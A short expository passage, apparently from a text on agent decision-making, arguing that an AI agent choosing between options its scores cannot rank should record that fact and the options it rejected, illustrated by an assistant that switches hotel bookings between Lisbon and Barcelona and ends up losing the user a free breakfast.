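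When an agent chooses between actions that the scores cannot rank, it should record that the scores didn't determine its choice, so that an auditor doesn't mistake the choice for a preference. It should also record the options it turned down. Suppose an assistant has booked a hotel in Lisbon with free breakfast. It finds a hotel in Barcelona that it can't rank against the Lisbon one, and switches to it. Later it finds the same Lisbon hotel without breakfast, can't rank that against Barcelona either, and switches back. Each choice was reasonable by itself, but the user has lost a free breakfast and gained nothing. If the assistant had checked its record, it would have seen that the last offer was worse than one it had already given up.
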